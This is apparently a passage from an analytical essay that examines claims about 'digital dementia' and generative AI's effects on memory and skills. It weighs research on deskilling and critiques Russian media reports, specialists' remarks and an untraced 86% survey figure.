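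Few experiments follow the same people for long. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with an AI before being taught the material, then tracked them for seven weeks. Whether the students kept what they had learned depended on how they practised afterwards. But all of them used the AI at the start, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without it. A 2026 commentary, *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, calls for more delayed tests of memory and describes AI's long-term effects on knowledge and skills as still unexamined.

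### Losing skills people already have

There is a reasonable argument that skills decline through disuse, but it applies to people who are already competent rather than to students, who are still learning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial automation in the 1980s, noted that when machines take over routine work, operators lose the practice they need for the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

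Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, cite Bainbridge's argument as a reason to worry about office work. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many said their effort had moved from doing the task to checking and adapting the AI's output.

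In this survey, Lee's team asked people how much effort they believed they had made. The team didn't test anyone's ability to think, so the results don't prove that AI weakens critical thinking, although people often cite them as proof. Spending less effort on a routine email may be sensible, and someone who trusts AI too much today might have trusted a colleague too much ten years ago.

Tests of how professionals perform without AI after using it are rarer, and their results conflict. Contractor and Reyes describe two from 2026. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Autor and colleagues found that senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not.

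The closest thing to direct evidence of a lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found such growths fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in their patients or workload could account for some of the drop. The study also didn't test whether their detection rate would recover after a few months without AI.

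## How did the term spread in Russian media, and what do Russian specialists say?

The Moscow publisher AST brought out a Russian translation of Spitzer's book, Spitzer (2014), six years before Kurpatov spoke in Davos. AST called it *Антимозг* ("Anti-brain"), dropping the word "dementia" from the title. By 2018 Nechunaev had cited Spitzer in his article about students.

Kurpatov's talk followed in January 2020. According to a student's worksheet on the talk, someone posted a video of it in 2023, and the student considered its subject still topical. The assignment shows that teachers were using the talk years later, but it is little evidence of how many people watched it.

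It is unconfirmed whether press reports in January 2020 used the words "digital dementia". The phrase attributed to Kurpatov by name is "digital autism", so his talk may have spread the worry without the term "digital dementia". Two Russian articles from July 2026 name him, but one is about Sberbank's survey of attitudes to AI and the other is about psychology as a career. Other people gave the warnings about digital dementia that summer.

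### A "diagnosis" for people who rely on AI

On 17 July 2026 the newspaper Аргументы и факты published *Бот вместо мозга* ("A bot instead of a brain"), by Yulia Borta. She writes in her introduction that search engines save people from memorising facts, satellite navigation saves them from learning routes, and AI sometimes saves them from thinking. She says that a diagnosis of "digital dementia" has appeared for people who depend on these tools.

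"Digital dementia" is not a diagnosis in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A dementia diagnosis in ICD-11 requires a marked decline in at least two mental abilities, such as memory and language. ICD-11 classifies cases by cause, including Alzheimer's disease and damage to blood vessels, and does not list phones or chatbots among the causes.

The nearest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over playing video games and keeps playing despite serious harm. The diagnosis is based on behaviour and doesn't require memory loss. Borta's introduction conflates dependence with dementia, although people can be dependent on something without losing their mental abilities, and most people with dementia aren't dependent on anything digital.

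Russian psychiatrists have made the same point about the classification. In *Информационная психиатрия* ("Information psychiatry"), Neznanov, Kotsyubinsky and Kotsyubinsky (2025) note that neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, includes a diagnosis for problematic use of the internet, social networks or digital media. They also say it is unsettled whether heavy use causes mental illness in children and adolescents. They are critical of the internet, which they compare to a tsunami of rubbish hitting people's heads, so they had every reason to mention a diagnosis if there was one.

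Six weeks after Borta's article, the same newspaper ran *Игры разума* ("Mind games"), which promotes computer exercises for keeping the mind active, with a headline describing the computer as a "medicine" for dementia. The two articles don't strictly contradict each other, since an older person doing memory exercises and a student having a chatbot write an essay use computers very differently. But "medicine" is as much an exaggeration as "diagnosis", because the lower rates of impairment among older computer users don't prove that computers protect them.

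Other commentators were also shifting their attention from phones to AI. On 22 July the radio station Говорит Москва quoted Ekaterina Tur, a doctor specialising in psychosomatic illness, who said that early dementia was becoming more common and recommended reading a book instead of asking AI everything. She gave no figures in the quoted remarks. In September REGIONS.RU introduced advice from the psychologist Dmitry Deulin with a milder and more plausible warning that gadgets and neural networks may affect people's ability to make their own decisions.

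### Dementia in children?

Andrey Kondrakhin, a general physician, gave the most alarming version. *Деменция у зумеров* ("Dementia in zoomers"), published by VSE42.RU on 5 September, reported comments he had made to another outlet, NEWS.ru. He argued that adults trained their brains by learning to tell AI images from real ones, whereas "zoomers" were born with AI and don't see it as foreign. He said children therefore get information by short cuts and never widen their limits, so dementia may begin to set in.

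The chronology is wrong, because zoomers are usually defined as people born between about 1997 and 2012, and the youngest were around ten when ChatGPT came out. Kondrakhin also complained that children double-check everything on a computer, which is odd evidence of weak critical thinking. Whether the habit shows weak thinking depends on what they check and whether they understand the answer.

He described dementia as a state of the body, not a disease. This is partly right, because doctors use the word for a set of symptoms that several diseases can cause, but those symptoms must include a serious loss of ability. Children can develop dementia, usually from rare genetic disorders, and lose skills they once had, such as speaking or walking. VSE42.RU's report cites no study showing that AI has caused dementia in any child.

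Some warnings were about adults using phones. In July the neurologist Igor Matsokin told Lenta.ru that reading a news feed while eating raises the risk of dementia. In September RuNews24.ru summarised an interview with Irina Milyukhina, who heads a centre for neurodegenerative diseases at the Institute of the Human Brain in St Petersburg. According to the summary, she said that chronic stress from notifications destroys the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. She also recommended hearing aids as one form of protection.

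The case for hearing aids is much better supported than the claim about notifications. In *Dementia prevention, intervention, and care* (2024), Gill Livingston and colleagues on the Lancet Commission listed 14 risk factors that people or governments can do something about, including untreated hearing loss, high blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and physical inactivity. Screen time and notifications are not on the list. Heavy phone use could still matter indirectly if it kept someone from exercising or seeing friends, but then the advice should be to do those things.

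### "Not a diagnosis"

The psychiatrist Alexey Vilkov gave the clearest reply, in a REGIONS.RU report of 17 September. He described "digital dementia" as a label for information overload, with poorer short-term memory, tiredness, weak concentration and difficulty learning anything new without a search engine. In true dementia, nerve cells die and the loss is irreversible. In the "digital" kind, he said, the brain gets used to not memorising and its connections weaken from disuse, but the symptoms are reversible.

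Vilkov's list of the conditions behind early dementia includes heredity, vascular problems, diabetes, head injuries and lack of movement, and overlaps considerably with the Lancet Commission's. His explanation of "digital" dementia is weaker, because a week of bad sleep can cause tiredness and poor concentration, so weakened connections aren't needed to explain them.

Vilkov had told readers that the changes were reversible, but the headlines undercut that message. VSE42.RU, which had published Kondrakhin's warning less than two weeks earlier, reported that a psychiatrist "assures" readers that gadgets won't make them feeble-minded, while adding that they have already begun forgetting names "and this is only the beginning".

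Other specialists avoided the word "dementia" and talked about attention. The paediatrician Pavel Berezhansky, a professor at Sechenov University in Moscow, told Вести in September that young people often fail to recall something because they never took it in properly. He blamed smartphones, but also multitasking, anxiety, chronic stress, inactivity and vitamin deficiencies. In July the neuropsychologist Marina Ebergard told Channel One that specialists cannot yet claim that heavy gadget use will physically change children's brains, but she expected children who use gadgets a lot to be more anxious and less able to concentrate.

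The neurologist Elena Surskaya told RT that forgetfulness is increasingly common among young patients as well as old ones. Clinic visits can reveal a new kind of complaint, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because more young people may now be seeing doctors about lapses they would once have ignored.

### The 86% figure

Both reports of Vilkov's comments open with the claim that 86% of people aged 16 to 28 have noticed problems with memory and concentration. REGIONS.RU credits the figure to Forbes and lists the supposed causes as information noise, social media and fatigue. But its subheading attributes to Vilkov the claim that 86% of young people complain of memory problems "because of gadgets". By the next day, VSE42.RU had repeated the figure without a source.

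Hi-News.ru summarised the Forbes Russia article on 2 July. Its summary doesn't give the 86% figure, but mentions surveys in which the overwhelming majority of people aged 16 to 28 complained that it was hard to focus on one task. These may or may not include the survey behind the 86% figure. That survey is untraced, so it is unknown who conducted it, how many people took part or what they were asked.

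The wording matters because almost anyone could truthfully agree that they have "noticed problems" with memory or concentration at some point, though 14% apparently did not.

The American study *Rising Cognitive Disability as a Public Health Concern Among US Adults* (Ka-Ho Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses answers to a stricter question. In a national telephone survey, people said whether a physical, mental or emotional condition caused them serious difficulty in concentrating, remembering or making decisions. YPulse's *More young people are experiencing cognitive issues than a decade ago* reports the study's finding that the share of people aged 18 to 39 with self-reported focus and memory problems rose from 5.1% to 9.7%. A later YPulse article, *“Brain rot” isn’t just a meme for Gen Z* (2026), traces the starting figure to Yale School of Medicine and uses the term "self-reported cognitive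 disability".

In one group, 86% had "noticed problems", while just under 10% of a roughly similar age group in another country reported serious difficulty. The figures are compatible because the second question asked about much more serious problems. The American study is probably also the source of Hi-News.ru's statement that complaints have nearly doubled in ten years. If so, a Russian reader who sees both numbers in one story could easily conclude that the 86% figure has doubled in that time, which nobody has shown.

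Self-reports can show how people feel, and repeating the same question for years can reveal a real change in that. The rise in the American data deserves an explanation, but it could reflect worse memory, more stress, poorer sleep, long-term effects of COVID-19 or a greater willingness to admit to problems. A survey like this can't identify gadgets as the cause unless it also measures gadget use, and even then, the reported problems could be leading people to use gadgets more.

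### Adaptation or decline?

The neuroscientists interviewed by Forbes Russia rejected the idea of decline, according to Hi-News.ru's summary. They called the change a cognitive transformation. In their view, the brain adapts to its environment, so young people get worse at learning by rote and better at finding information, checking it and switching between tasks. They also distinguished feeling forgetful from having an objective impairment. People with real brain damage often don't notice it, and their relatives raise the alarm when they get lost on a familiar street.

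The distinction is helpful, though some people in the early stages of dementia do notice that something is wrong, and persistent new memory complaints in an older person are worth investigating. The optimistic claim of "transformation" needs evidence as much as the claim of "dementia" does. Growing up with a phone may give people practice at switching tasks, but the heavy multitaskers in Ophir's experiment were slower at it.

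In his November interview with Коммерсантъ, Alexander Maksimenko argued that adaptation is reversible, citing a 2025 experiment by Noah Castelo and colleagues in which blocking mobile internet for two weeks improved people's sustained attention. The experiment, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones*, randomly assigned 467 people to start the block either immediately or two weeks later. Participants completed a computer task that measured their attention and reported how they felt. During the block, they could still make calls, send texts and use the internet on a computer.

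This is better evidence on reversibility than anything in the July and September warnings. If phones had killed the relevant nerve cells, two weeks without mobile internet shouldn't have helped much. But the participants had volunteered to give up mobile internet, they knew when the block was on, and many didn't keep to it. The improvement also doesn't show that anyone's attention returned to where it would have been without a smartphone.

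Maksimenko also cited contrary evidence, both the link between media multitasking and less grey matter and research linking passive social media use to lower activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control. He immediately added that correlations don't prove causation.

He regards the "Google effect" as a strategy rather than degradation, but he worries more about navigation. In a 2017 study by Amir-Homayoun Javadi and colleagues, people following satnav directions showed much less activity in the hippocampus than people finding their own way. But lower activity during a guided journey only shows that the person isn't planning a route, not that they've lost the ability to plan one.

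### Medical journals and Kurpatov's influence

Russian medical journals have covered the subject, but often under other names. Neznanov and colleagues describe it as anxiety, neuroticism and a breakdown of social norms. Shavlovskaya's *The problem of digital overload* (2025), published in the S.S. Korsakov Journal of Neurology and Psychiatry, discusses cognitive impairments in young people. Seven of its 29 references concern "digital dementia" by name, including a South Korean study of smartphone dependency, a review of Spitzer's book and an analysis of Twitter posts.

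Four other references are about Recognan, a Russian brand of citicoline, which doctors there prescribe for cognitive problems, including those that follow strokes and head injuries. Shavlovskaya wrote or co-wrote three of them. That is a reason to ask for good trials before treating digital overload with a drug, especially when sleep and fewer notifications are cheaper. It doesn't prove a commercial interest or make her account of young people's difficulties wrong.

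Shavlovskaya does not cite Kurpatov. Her sources on digital dementia are all foreign, which suggests that the term reached this part of Russian medicine through Spitzer and the international literature. Neither Kondrakhin nor Vilkov mentions Kurpatov in their reported press comments, and Borta's introduction does not attribute the "diagnosis" to anyone.

Very little of the term's spread can be traced directly to Kurpatov. His indirect influence could be much larger, because a journalist who watched the Davos video in 2020 might write about digital dementia in 2026 without crediting him. Counting how often Russian newspapers used the phrase before and after the talk would be one way to check. A sharp rise in early 2020 would suggest that he contributed, but the pandemic began within weeks and moved much of Russian school and office life onto screens, which would have given people another reason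 to worry about them.

No direct criticism of the Davos argument by a named Russian scientist or journalist has been found either, nor has any reply from Kurpatov. If Kurpatov means "dementia" as a metaphor, he and Vilkov may disagree mainly about the word.
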